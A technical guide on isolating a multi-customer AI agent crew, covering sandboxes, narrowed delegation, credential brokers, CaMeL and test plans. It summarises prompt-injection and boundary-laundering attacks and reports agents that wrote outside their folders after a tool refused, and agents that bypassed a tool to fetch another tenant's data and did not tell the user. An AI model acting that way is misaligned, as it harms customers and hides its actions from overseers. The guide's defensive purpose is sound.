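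For the 50-customer crew, one sandbox per agent is the best default. Separate processes under one user account are a poor substitute. In tests by Li and colleagues, a process could read the environment variables, including API keys, of any other process under the same user.

### Narrowing a grant when work is delegated

Agents often start other agents. If the coder starts a subagent to draw a chart, the subagent should get less authority than the coder has. *DelegateGuard* (2026) makes this a rule: a grant states its purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the permitted operations, the places data may go and how many more times the holder may delegate. A child's grant can narrow any of these but can't add anything that its parent lacked. For permissions, this means

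child's grant = parent's grant ∩ child's request,

where ∩ keeps only what appears in both. The model can write the request, but ordinary code has to work out the result.

Suppose the coder may read customer 17's files and sales until 3 p.m. and may delegate once. It requests a subagent with access to the files and the web. The subagent gets the files only, can't start agents of its own, and loses its access by 3 p.m.

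Under this rule, a supervising agent that hands out web access, sales data and mail must hold all three, so whoever compromises it gets all three. The solution is to separate the right to delegate a tool from the right to use it. In *DelegateGuard*, a trusted component turns the user's authorization into the first grant. In the 50-customer crew, the runtime can do this and issue the three agents' grants itself, so that a supervising model decides only which agent works next. *L3M* has a related safeguard: an agent can issue grants to its children but never to itself.

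Cancelling a grant should also cancel every grant derived from it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), which assumes that an attacker may control any agent's model, adds that every privileged action should be traceable to a chain of delegation. If customer 17 finds an email it didn't want, the log should show which agent sent it, who delegated the work and which employee approved the task.

Narrower grants don't prevent an agent from persuading another agent to act for it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* identifies a form of the confused deputy problem in systems with several agents, and proposes access rules that the system enforces on all of them. For this crew, one such rule could bar the reporter from sending raw sales rows, whoever asks for them.

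### What three coding agents do in practice

Li and colleagues ran thirteen experiments on three command-line coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Each run started in a new container with no route to the internet. All three agents used the same model, so differences between them came mainly from their runtimes, prompts and tools. The experiments covered several permission settings, from the default to one that skips permission checks.

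In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued tool calls directly. This showed whether the runtime would block an action regardless of what a model decided. In others, a real model worked on the task five times per condition. In a third kind, a model checked permissions. Li and colleagues judged the results by the state of the container, not by what the tools reported.

A follow-up check covered 25 of the 116 operating-system mechanisms, mainly those for which documentation couldn't show whether code or only a prompt enforced a limit. It confirmed the earlier analysis for 16 mechanisms, refined it for seven, and changed the verdict on two that had seemed to be missing. Agents do give tasks an identifier, but it can refer to a wrapper instead of the process doing the work. They also label messages with a sender, but only as text.

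The most important finding for a crew is that access checks were built into individual tools rather than applied to the whole process. With permission checks off, Gemini CLI's agent wrote outside the project folder in all five runs with a real model. In four of those runs, its file tool had already refused the write. Network checks had the same gap. Codex CLI did better in its two stricter settings, which use a kernel-enforced sandbox.

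Subagents inherited their parents' permissions. In all 45 runs, across three agents and three permission settings, a subagent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could. In these products, a team that wants a subagent to have fewer permissions than its parent therefore has to enforce the limit from outside.

Cancelling work was also unreliable. Claude Code reported that it had stopped a task while the process kept running, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping tasks. Codex CLI stopped tasks correctly. To revoke an agent's access, a crew should cancel the agent's credentials and destroy its sandbox rather than rely on the agent's own stop command.

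When the permission-checking models in Claude Code and Codex CLI failed to give a valid answer, the runtime blocked the action in all ten combinations tested. Agents also made up for some missing protections. Most file tools didn't check whether someone else had changed a file, but in all 99 valid runs the model preserved the other change by rereading the file or adding to the end of it. A different model might not do the same.

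The scripted runs are strong evidence about these versions of the products because the outcome didn't depend on a model's choices. The real-model runs are weaker evidence. Five results out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 57 percent, and all of these runs used the same model with no person present. The experiments measured whether limits held, not how often attacks succeed.

### Separate processes, shared text

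Even with perfect grants, messages between agents are harder to check than those inside OpenSSH. OpenSSH's child process sends requests to the monitor in a fixed format, with a length and a request type number, and the monitor can reject anything else. Agents usually exchange ordinary sentences, and each agent's model receives the other agents' messages in the same context as its instructions.

Suppose a web page contains a planted instruction. The researcher copies it into its notes, the coder reads the notes, and the reporter reads the coder's summary. The three sandboxes have separate memory and permissions, but the same text has entered all three contexts. If the coder follows the instruction, the attacker can exploit the coder's access to sales data even though no process crossed a sandbox boundary.

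Jing and colleagues argue that one agent's message should be a bounded contribution to another's work, not a control signal. The simplest way to do this is to start each agent with a fresh context and pass it only typed output, meaning values in a fixed format. The researcher might return

```json
{"year": 2026, "quarter": 3, "industry_growth_percent": 4.2}
```

Code outside the model checks that each value is a number in a sensible range and discards everything else. Unlike a number, a free-text field such as `notes` could contain an instruction, so the format should have no free text unless its only reader is a person or a model without tools.

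Typed output loses some information. If a footnote explains that the 4.2 percent excludes a large merger, the coder won't see it. The values can also be false. In experiments by Li and colleagues, agents accepted a wrong time from a tool in all 15 runs. A wrong date in a note changed nothing in 30 runs because the agents checked the clock. A second source is therefore worth checking when a wrong number would matter.

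### AgentSandbox's temporary agents

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentSandbox, which protects a personal assistant by dividing it into a persistent agent and temporary agents. The persistent agent keeps the user's profile and never contacts outside services. Each temporary agent starts with a fresh context, does one task and then disappears. A data minimizer selects the information each temporary agent receives. A firewall with fixed rules checks the temporary agent's messages to and from outside services, and a filter checks its answer before the persistent agent reads it.

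For a trip to Paris, the temporary agent might receive the travel dates but not the user's social security number. If a hotel service returns a planted instruction to send that number, the agent can't comply because it doesn't have the number.

Zhang and colleagues tested the design with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks with planted attacks. Averaged over four groups of tasks, attack success fell from 44.4 to 4.3 percent. (The paper's text gives the undefended agent's attack success as 58.84 percent, but its results table lists that figure as task success under attack.) Task success without attacks was 82.0 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for the undefended agent. A simpler defense, in which a model picks the necessary tools in advance, reduced attack success to 8.9 percent but also lowered task success to 71.2 percent.

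These are good results for a small loss in performance, but the main comparison used one style of attack and an old model. Only the firewall's fixed rules resemble OpenSSH's monitor. The data minimizer and the filter follow policies written as prompts, so an attacker may be able to mislead them.

### IsolateGPT's hub and spokes

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) covers assistants that run apps from different companies. Each app runs in a "spoke", a separate process with its own model instance and memory. A central hub chooses the apps for a user's request and carries messages between them. The parts that pass messages are ordinary code and accept only formats that the receiving app has declared. When one app requests something from another, the hub asks the user for permission and adds a warning if the request doesn't fit the hub's plan.

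In one test, a user wanted the cheaper of two rides, and one ride-sharing app included an instruction to add $10 to its competitor's fare. The instruction worked when both apps shared a context. With IsolateGPT, it stayed in the spoke of the app that included it, and the fares were correct.

In a larger test, Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks. Without isolation, 20.2 percent succeeded. With isolation, 7.6 percent reached a permission dialog, and every dialog included a warning. The remaining risk depends on whether users read the warnings, which the test didn't measure.

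Both systems completed the benchmark tasks equally well. The overhead was under 30 percent for about three quarters of requests, but requests that needed several apps took 65 seconds on average instead of 30. A sample of requests cost 1.85 times as much. The tests approved every permission automatically, so real delays would be longer. Much of the extra time went into planning, and Wu and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce it.

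IsolateGPT doesn't try to prevent an attack within a single app, such as an email that takes over the mail app. *ACE* (2025) later found that malicious app descriptions could also distort the hub's plans, and that malicious outputs could disrupt their execution. *ACE* proposes making the plan from trusted information alone and checking it before any app runs.

### CaMeL's fixed plan

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, also makes its plan before reading anything untrusted. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in restricted Python. For customer 17, a simplified version might be

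```python
page   = fetch_page(REPORT_URL)
growth = quarantined_model("Q3 industry growth, as a number", page)
sales  = query_sales(quarter=3)
text   = quarantined_model("Compare these figures", sales, growth)
send_mail(to=ACCOUNT_ADDRESS, body=text)
```

A second, quarantined model reads the web page but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before `send_mail` runs, the interpreter can check that the recipient may read everything that went into `text`. An instruction planted in the page could make `growth` wrong, but it couldn't add another email, because the planning model never sees the page.

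This guarantee applies to a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can fail in a crew even when every agent uses CaMeL. The supervising agent's program may insert text from a web page into its message to the reporter. The reporter treats that message as its user's request, so its planning model reads the text as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and prove that it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted tool, as long as agents can put tool results into the instructions they pass on.

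The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and data, which that model can refer to by name but can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and labels stay attached to data as it moves between agents.

The tests used a version of AgentDojo in which a supervising agent directs two to four others, with 949 attacks for each model and set-up:

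| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past individual CaMeL agents involved boundary laundering. But most of the improvement came from two older models, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to a model would probably succeed more often than the attacks in this benchmark did. CaMeL has the advantage that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack.

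CaMeL can greatly reduce the share of tasks that agents complete. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent. But on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial tasks for a supervising agent and four specialists, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. Task success also fell substantially on their version of AgentDojo, so a team should test its own tasks before assuming that the loss will be small.

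Most failures happened because the program was finalized before the agent had seen any data. If a query returns figures for the wrong month, an ordinary agent may notice and try again, while a CaMeL program may carry on with the wrong figures.

The interpreter can also miss indirect influence, according to a critique by Garby, Gordon and Sands that Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to false and changes it to true only if a web page reports growth above 5 percent. When the growth is lower, `urgent` can keep its trusted label even though its value reveals something about the page. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL can leak information when it retries after an error, which multi-CaMeL avoids by not retrying. In both designs, untrusted data can still determine which of the planned branches runs.

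The 50-customer crew may be able to avoid much of this drawback because its work follows the same order each time. A developer can write the plan once, as ordinary code that collects public figures, runs the analysis and sends one summary to a fixed address. Models fill in the values and write the text, but they don't choose the next step. The coder can still try several scripts inside its own sandbox, which preserves most of the flexibility the task needs. A request that doesn't fit the plan, such as sending the summary to a new supplier, should wait for an employee of customer 17 to approve it.

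## Moving a working crew to isolated execution

The 50-customer crew is already in service, so its developers have to add isolation while it keeps running. They should first take the shared passwords out of the process, then separate the customers' files and memory, and only then narrow what each agent may use. Each change lowers the highest reach of a single tool call:

| Change | What one compromised call can still reach | Highest reach |
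|---|---|---|
| None yet | All four resources of 50 customers | 200 |
| A broker releases only the current customer's database and mailbox access | 50 workspaces, 50 memories, 1 database scope, 1 mailbox | 102 |
| Each session gets only its customer's workspace and memory | 1 of each resource | 4 |
| The researcher keeps only files and memory | 1 workspace, 1 memory | 2 for the researcher |

The coder and the reporter can get their own grants at the same time, with a reach of 2 for the coder and 1 for the reporter. The researcher's reach can eventually drop to 0, but that change can wait because it requires splitting every request into a public and a private part.

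The two largest changes reduce reach equally, by 98 pairs each. If the team separated files and memory first, a compromised call could reach 1 workspace, 1 memory, 50 database scopes and 50 mailboxes, which is also 102. Moving passwords to the broker should come first because a stolen password may work from an attacker's own computer until somebody revokes it, while a script's access to a folder ends with the script. That change also breaks less, because only `query_sales` and `send_mail` need new code, whereas moving files affects every script that opens one. Without a broker, the new sandboxes would need the old passwords inside them, so the team would have to change the same tools twice.

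The opposite order makes sense for a team that can rent sandboxes this week but needs months to build a broker. Network rules don't change the count, but the team should add them along with the sandboxes, because a script with a reach of 4 and an open internet connection can still send one customer's data to anyone.

### Revoking the old passwords

The broker changes nothing while the old passwords still work. A script that finds `DATABASE_URL` can bypass the broker, and the reach stays at 200. Deleting the variable isn't enough, because copies spread. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, the US standards agency notes that keys and tokens often sit unprotected in configuration files, Markdown files and logs. Many agents keep their memory in Markdown files, so a password could even survive in an old note. Revoking the password makes every copy useless:

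1. Create new database and mail credentials that only the broker knows.
2. Change `query_sales` and `send_mail` to go through the broker.
3. Watch the database and mail logs for programs that still use the old accounts, such as a forgotten nightly job, and move those too.
4. Remove the old passwords from settings and container images, and restart every process that had them.
5. Revoke the passwords and close any open connections. PostgreSQL checks a password only when a connection begins, so an old connection would otherwise keep working.
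6. Try the old passwords from the crew's machine and make sure they fail.

The figure of 102 also assumes that the process serves one customer at a time. If it serves *k* customers at once, it has *k* open channels to the broker, and a compromised script may be able to use all of them. The reach is then 100 + 2*k*, or 120 with ten customers and 200 with all 50. An easy temporary fix is to run each session in its own process under its own user account, though all those accounts can still open the shared folders.

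### What usually breaks

A crew that grew up in one process depends on many things that nobody wrote down. Five of them cause most of the trouble, and each needs an explicit channel in its place:

| What the crew relied on | How it fails | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Files passed by path | The coder names `/work/17/chart.png`, but the reporter's sandbox has no such file | The runtime copies the file across after checking it |
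| Services on `localhost` | Inside a sandbox, `localhost` means the sandbox itself | A relay to one named service |
| Packages installed during a run | The package site is unreachable | A prebuilt image, with a package mirror for anything missing |
| Long-lived browser logins | Each new browser profile starts logged out | Access through the broker, or a saved login for one customer |
| A shell in the shared process for debugging | There is no shared process to open | Logs outside the sandbox, and a temporary shell in one session |

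*How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Sandbox Infrastructure* (Cundric, 2026) describes how Browser Use, a company that runs web agents, moves files in and out of its sandboxes. The control plane, a service outside the sandbox, holds the credentials for cloud storage. When files in the workspace change, the sandbox requests presigned URLs from the control plane. These are web addresses that each permit one particular upload or download. The sandbox then uploads the files directly to storage without holding the credentials. Anyone who copies a presigned URL can use it until it expires, so it should expire quickly.

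For local services, Anthropic connects a container with no network to a proxy outside it through a socket, a special file that two programs can use to exchange data. If a program requires a `localhost` port, a small relay inside the container forwards that port to the socket, so the program's code doesn't have to change. The proxy must allow only the services that the session needs, or the relay will give the container access to the whole internal network again.

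Prebuilt images can make sessions faster to start as well as safer. According to *Don’t Build Agents, Build Environments*, hamel.dev's notes on a talk by an employee of the sandbox company Modal, the financial software company Ramp rebuilds its machine image every 30 minutes with everything installed. An agent takes a ready machine, fetches the latest code and starts work in under a second. In Anthropic's sample container, Python packages with compiled parts, such as NumPy, have to be in the image because the writable folders are set to `noexec`, which stops programs in them from running and compiled code from loading.

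Browser logins are the hardest to replace because some websites offer no other way to get access. If the reporter must use such a site, the broker can store customer 17's login and load it only into customer 17's browser. An attacker who compromises that session could still steal customer 17's login, but not another customer's.

Debugging can become easier. Browser Use runs the same image in a microVM in production and in a Docker container on developers' laptops, so an engineer can try to reproduce a failure without opening a customer's session. But the two environments don't behave identically, as Perot and Chen found with container names under gVisor, so compatibility tests should use the same kind of sandbox as production.

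### Wrapping the crew, moving its tools or redesigning it

A team can wrap the whole crew in a sandbox, move only the tools into sandboxes, or redesign the crew. All three options need the broker, so the team can wait to choose until the old passwords are gone.

| Approach | What the team changes | Reach with one sandbox per session | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrap the crew | Start-up, storage and network settings | 4 | The three agents share all of one customer's access |
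| Move only the tools | Each tool that runs code or opens files | 4 for those tools, up to 200 for the runtime | A bad plugin in the runtime still affects every customer |
| Redesign the crew | The agents, their messages and their grants | 2 or less for each agent | The most work, and some tasks need a new plan |

Pirch and colleagues tested 16 attacks on OpenClaw and on its wrapper, NemoClaw. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw, and 11 succeeded against NemoClaw. The wrapper blocked attempts to overwrite the agent's program, change its configuration, list environment variables, steal stored credentials and fetch arbitrary web pages. It blocked none of the five attacks on the separation between users, skills and memory, because everyone still shared one agent inside the wrapper. The 50-customer crew therefore needs a wrapper around each session, not one around the whole crew.

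Wrapping a working crew in a sandbox can take little new code. Perot and Chen got three existing agents running in gVisor mainly by changing container images and configuration files. Their demonstration switched off authentication, though, so a real service would need more work. The model provider's key can move out of the sandbox. Anthropic's agent software has a setting that sends model requests to a proxy, which adds the key. Spending limits, approvals and logs have to move outside too, since a compromised script could alter anything that shares its sandbox.

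Browser Use first sandboxed its tools and later sandboxed whole agents. Cundric considered the earlier design secure, because model-written code already ran separately from the company's secrets. But the agent loop ran on the same backend as the company's public interface, so every new release killed all running agents, and an agent that used a lot of memory slowed the interface for everyone.

Each agent now has its own microVM, which boots in under a second and receives only a session token, a session ID and the control plane's address. The control plane keeps the conversation history, makes the model calls and enforces cost limits. If a sandbox fails, a new one can continue the conversation from where it stopped.

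In exchange, Browser Use has to deploy three services instead of one, and every operation takes an extra network hop. Cundric calls the added latency "noise" next to model response times but gives no measurements. The claim is plausible. At an assumed 20 milliseconds per hop, the extra hops for 30 model calls and 30 tool calls would add 1.2 seconds to a session in which the model responses alone take 15 to 90 seconds. Cundric also doesn't report how long the migration took.

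Anthropic's hosted agent service did the opposite and moved the agent loop out of the container. But both companies now keep the session's history and the credentials outside the sandbox that runs the model's code, and this matters more than where the loop runs. Pirch and colleagues point out that moving functions out of an agent's core helps only if those functions also lose privileges.

After the broker, the best next step for this crew is to put a wrapper around each session, because it reduces the reach to 4 with few code changes and also confines plugins. A team that wrote its whole runtime and has only one dangerous tool may reasonably move just that tool. The redesign can follow, starting with the researcher, which reads the open web.

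### Rolling out the change

Before enforcing any new rule, the team should record which sessions use which customers' resources. At four sessions a day for each customer, the crew runs 200 sessions a day. If a task occurs in one session out of 200, one day's record has a 37 percent chance of missing it, and a week's record has less than a 0.1 percent chance. Capturing month-end reports takes a full month of recording, however many sessions the crew runs.

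The record may include things the crew should not be doing. If a bug makes customer 17's sessions read customer 23's folder, a rule generated from the record would allow that access. Before generating rules from the record, the team should establish that no session may use another customer's data. Any recorded access that breaks this rule is then either a fault to repair or an administrative job that needs its own account.

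The team needs to sort shared memory before dividing it. Some notes may have no clear owner, and others may combine facts about two customers. Setting these aside for a person to review is safer than guessing where they belong. Installed packages should come from a clean image, not from the old machine.

Enforcement can then begin with a test customer and a few real ones. Moving five customers protects them only if the old process loses access to their data at the same time. Otherwise, a compromised session for any of the other 45 can still open the five customers' files. The storage change should remove each moved customer's workspace and memory from the old process's reach, which falls from 102 to 92 after five customers. The reach of the crew as a whole doesn't fall to 4 until nearly everyone has moved.

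The new path should fail closed, so `query_sales` returns an error if the broker doesn't answer. Falling back to a shared connection would repeat the mistake of the silent fallback in CrewAI's old code tool. But with failing closed, a broker outage stops sales queries for all 50 customers, which adds up to about 43 minutes a month if the broker is down 0.1 percent of the time. A broker that keeps its session records in a database can run as several copies, so one can fail without stopping the service.

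An ordinary rollback would restore the previous release with its settings, including the shared password. Before revoking anything, the team should therefore prepare a fallback release that has the older tools but still uses the broker. If that fails too, the team can switch off the affected tool, and an employee can run urgent queries with a credential that covers one customer and expires within an hour. Some customers will have to wait for their reports, but no process will regain access to all 50 customers.

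### Official guidance

The most detailed official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA, and the national cyber security centers of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies list least privilege and credentials that expire with the job among the prerequisites for introducing agents at all. They recommend isolating agents at deployment to limit how far a failure spreads, and they also recommend preventing agents from writing to their own logs.

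The guidance also supports much of the rollout. It recommends fail-safe defaults and phased deployment, in which agents gain access gradually and lose some of it after failures. Such a rollback reduces what an agent can do, whereas restoring a shared password would increase it. However, the guidance groups its advice by stage, from design to operation, and doesn't give a sequence for repairing a crew that is already running. It is therefore compatible with replacing passwords before separating files, but doesn't require that order.

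The agencies are stricter, advising that agents be used only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A crew with access to private sales figures and mailboxes already exceeds that limit. A team that accepts this advice should limit the crew until isolation is in place, for example by having a person approve every email. At one email per session, that means 200 approvals a day, or about 33 minutes of work at ten seconds each. A team can manage this for a few weeks, but approval fatigue, which NIST also warns about, would make it a weak permanent control.

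The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in advice reprinted by New Business, recommends starting small, applying existing security practices from the start and planning for failure. It is too late to apply those practices from the start with this crew, but its operators can still start small by moving a few customers first.

NIST gives the clearest support for dealing with credentials early. In an August 2026 post, it criticizes shared credentials, long-lived keys and overly broad access, and argues that a short-lived agent needs equally short-lived credentials. It also acknowledges that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a prototype working. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October.

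NIST's formal controls for agents are less advanced. The agency is developing overlays that adapt SP 800-53, its general catalog of security controls, to particular kinds of AI system. On October 20, 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases, and the only draft it included was an outline for predictive AI. For now, a company whose customers ask for a formal NIST checklist has to adapt the general catalog on its own.

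## Testing whether the isolation holds

A checklist records which controls a company has installed, but not whether they work, so the 50-customer company has to test them itself. The most obvious test is for an engineer to log in as customer 17 and ask the crew for customer 23's sales, but a refusal shows only that the model declined that one request. The database might have returned the rows if the model had made the call.

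### Why a refusal is weak evidence

The same software can look secure or insecure depending on the model it uses. Pirch and colleagues ran 16 attacks on OpenClaw. All 16 succeeded when it used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, but only five of the same attacks succeeded when it used GPT-5.5, even though OpenClaw's isolation was the same both times. One of those five attacks read another user's data.

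A model can also read data it shouldn't before refusing to reveal it. When IronClaw used GPT-5.5, the model read another user's secret and then gave the attacker a redacted version. The study counts this as a failed attack because the attacker didn't get the secret. For a company that has to keep tenants apart, isolation failed because one user's data had already entered another user's session. A tester who read only the reply would have missed this failure.

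A model update can change test results even if the company's code stays the same. Baig and colleagues gave agents a tool that could fetch any of three tenants' data and told them, in a message styled as a system directive, to fetch the wrong tenant's data. GPT-5.4 mini complied in all 18 trials, while three GPT-5.6 models complied in none of 15. Agents also don't always report what they did. In 12 of 56 trials with a safer tool, agents bypassed the tool to get another tenant's data, and none of them told the user.

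Testing through prompts alone leaves out much of the system. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) describes a cross-tenant test in which no attack prompt succeeded, but the paper states that the test did not cover leaked database credentials or shared logs.

A boundary test should assume that the model has already made a hostile call. The simplest way to do this is to replace the model with a script that issues the calls, as Li and colleagues did in some of their experiments. The tester then checks the database, files and network for effects, and counts a call as blocked only if it was attempted.

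### Four agents watched from outside

The case study by Pirch and colleagues is a good template for such a test, although it used real models instead of a script. Each of the four agents, OpenClaw, NemoClaw, IronClaw and Nanobot, had its own virtual machine with a snapshot of a clean, fully configured installation. The test software restored this snapshot before every run so that nothing left over from one attack could affect the next. It then started the agent, attached a monitor, and either installed a malicious skill or sent the agent a message.

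The monitor used eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur, such as a file write or a network connection. It could record a forbidden write even if the agent later undid it. A monitor attached to one process can miss other processes which that process starts. It can also miss containers, because they start under Docker's own service instead of under the agent. Pirch and colleagues added filters for both cases.

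Each attack had up to three trials, and one success was enough to count the defense as broken. The table shows successful attacks out of those that applied to each agent:

| Target of the attacks | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Host files, settings and secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
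| Outgoing messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Logs and security audits | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 |

Sandboxing largely protected the host. Across the three agents that used it, only 2 of 15 attacks succeeded, and Pirch and colleagues attribute those two to minor mistakes. The agents were much worse at separating users. All four let one user read another's data. They also sent unauthorized messages to outsiders, although their designs assume that an agent only replies to people who contact it.

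A successful attack proves that a gap exists, but repeated failures don't prove that there is none, because an attack that works 20 percent of the time has a 51 percent chance of failing three times in a row. The totals are also a poor way to rank the agents. IronClaw avoided four attacks because it lacks the feature they targeted, and reading a list of contacts counts as much as rewriting the agent's own code.

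The study has other limits. It used recommended settings, so a cautious operator could do better, and it was designed to test direct attacks rather than longer attack chains. The main results come from one model, and the study tested other models only with OpenClaw and IronClaw. These limits do little to weaken the finding on cross-user access, since the four agents were built quite differently and all failed the same test.

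### Why NemoClaw failed between users

NemoClaw's sandbox protects the host, but both users were inside it, talking to the same copy of OpenClaw.

OpenClaw does not try to separate them. Its gateway, the central process that receives messages and passes them to agents, uses a session key to find the right conversation. Its *Security trust model* describes this key as "a routing selector, not an authorization token." By default, an agent running outside OpenClaw's own sandbox can read every session on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. This default probably explains the NemoClaw result, though the current documentation may not match the versions tested in the spring.

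Neither vendor considers this a bug. OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per gateway, meaning one person or a team whose members trust each other. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Enterprise Readiness and Admin Capability Guidance* lists multi-tenant isolation as "out of scope". It is therefore fair to object that the study tested a use the vendors don't support. But nothing in the product stops a company from connecting 50 customers to one gateway, and a company that does gets the same result.

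OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* recommends a complete instance for each tenant, with its own process, container, storage and credentials. Experimental commands now set up these instances. All tenants must still trust the operator and the host machine.

### A test plan for the 50-customer crew

The company can test its own crew without touching real customers' data. It creates two test tenants, numbers 51 and 52, on the same database and machines that the real customers use. Each gets one dummy record in each of the four resources, marked with a different random string:

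| Resource | Marked record | Where to look for access |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | A file containing the string | Storage logs, and the file before and after |
| Database | A sale with the string as its description | The database's query log, and the row before and after |
| Mailbox | An email with the string in its subject | The mail provider's log |
| Agent memory | A note containing the string | The memory store's log, and the note before and after |

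The test then has six steps:

1. Restore the system to a known state and start a session for tenant 51.
2. Replace the models with a script that can issue any tool call and, for `run_script`, supply any code.
3. Through each of the four tools, try to read and then change each of tenant 52's four resources.
4. Have each agent try the tools it was not granted.
5. Try everything that tenant 51's session is allowed to do.
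6. Swap the tenants and repeat.

Step 3 involves 4 tools × 4 resources × 2 kinds of access, or 32 attempts, for a total of 64 after the swap. Attempts that seem pointless, such as using `fetch_page` to reach a mailbox, take little time and sometimes reveal an unexpected path. Three agents and four tools make 12 combinations, of which the crew's grants allow four, so step 4 adds eight attempts per tenant. There are also six permitted actions to check per tenant: reading a file, writing a file, querying sales, sending an email, fetching a public page and loading the tenant's own notes. That makes 92 checks, which take about 15 minutes at ten seconds each.

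The tests need to include permitted actions because a tool that always fails would pass every other check. The main experiment in *Securing the Agent* ran 300 permitted and 300 forbidden searches on each design. If it had run only the forbidden ones, the store that filtered by tenant only after searching would have scored perfectly, even though filtering that late made it miss almost everything relevant.

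The test can also be faulty. Baig and colleagues found that an earlier version of one of their checks recorded a fixed verdict, so it could never fail. To catch this kind of fault, the company should run its test on a separate copy of the system with the customer filter removed. If the test still passes, it is faulty.

Searching the output for tenant 52's strings is useful but not sufficient, because an agent may summarize or redact what it read, so the access logs matter more. When the crew runs in microVMs, a monitor on the host can't see which files a script opens, but the database, the broker and the storage service still log the requests they receive.

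Two further runs check for leftover data and for errors that depend on timing. In the first, tenant 52's session starts right after tenant 51's on the same machine, and the tester searches it for tenant 51's strings. In the second, both sessions run at once, which can expose a connection pool that mixes up the tenants' connections.

The company should repeat the test after every change to a model, tool, framework, sandbox image, database table or network rule. It also has to keep the list of resources current. Baig and colleagues compare their list of permitted tables with the live database on every run, which exposed three incorrect entries. Similarly, if a developer adds an `invoices` table, the crew's test should fail until someone adds a marked invoice for each test tenant.

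### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the company also runs 300 varied attempts to cross from one tenant to the other, and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

so the 95 percent upper bound is about 1 percent. If the true rate were higher than that, a series of 300 trials would reveal at least one success more than 95 percent of the time. A handy approximation for *n* clean trials is 3/*n*.

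The bound applies only to attempts like those in the test. It is also valid only if the trials are independent, and sending an identical call to ordinary code 300 times is closer to one trial than to 300. Varying the tool, the arguments and the timing makes the bound more meaningful.

The trials do not bound the success rate of an attacker who adapts. Suppose exactly one of 10,000 possible inputs crosses the boundary. A test that picks 300 inputs at random has a 97 percent chance of missing it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

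More trials help slowly, since showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean trials. Baig and colleagues tested a tool whose only protection against a plausible request for another tenant's data was an instruction to the model. They reported no leaks in 33 trials, which still allowed a true rate of up to 10 percent. When they instead removed the tenant number from the tool, no call through it could name another tenant. The case for the crew's isolation should likewise rest mainly on which credentials, files and network paths exist, with trials used to check that the running system matches the design.

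### Logs the agents can't alter

Both the test and any later investigation depend on logs, and agents often control their own logs. In the case study by Pirch and colleagues, an attacker could tamper with the logs of every agent except Nanobot. Most agents log to a simple file that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite. NVIDIA notes that OpenClaw keeps its own session logs and that operators must export them by hand from each sandbox.

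The broker, the network proxy and the runtime should write the records for the 50-customer crew, since they handle every request and run outside the sandboxes. They send the records to a log service on another machine, using an account that can add entries but not change or delete them. The agents have no access to the log service, because even with an add-only account they could write false entries.

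*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists three techniques for making logs resist tampering: append-only storage, hash chains and anchoring outside the log.

In a hash chain, each record includes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the record before it. Changing record 500 changes its hash, so it no longer matches the hash stored in record 501. Someone who controls the log server could recalculate the whole chain, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate account. If it does this every hour, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour of records without detection.

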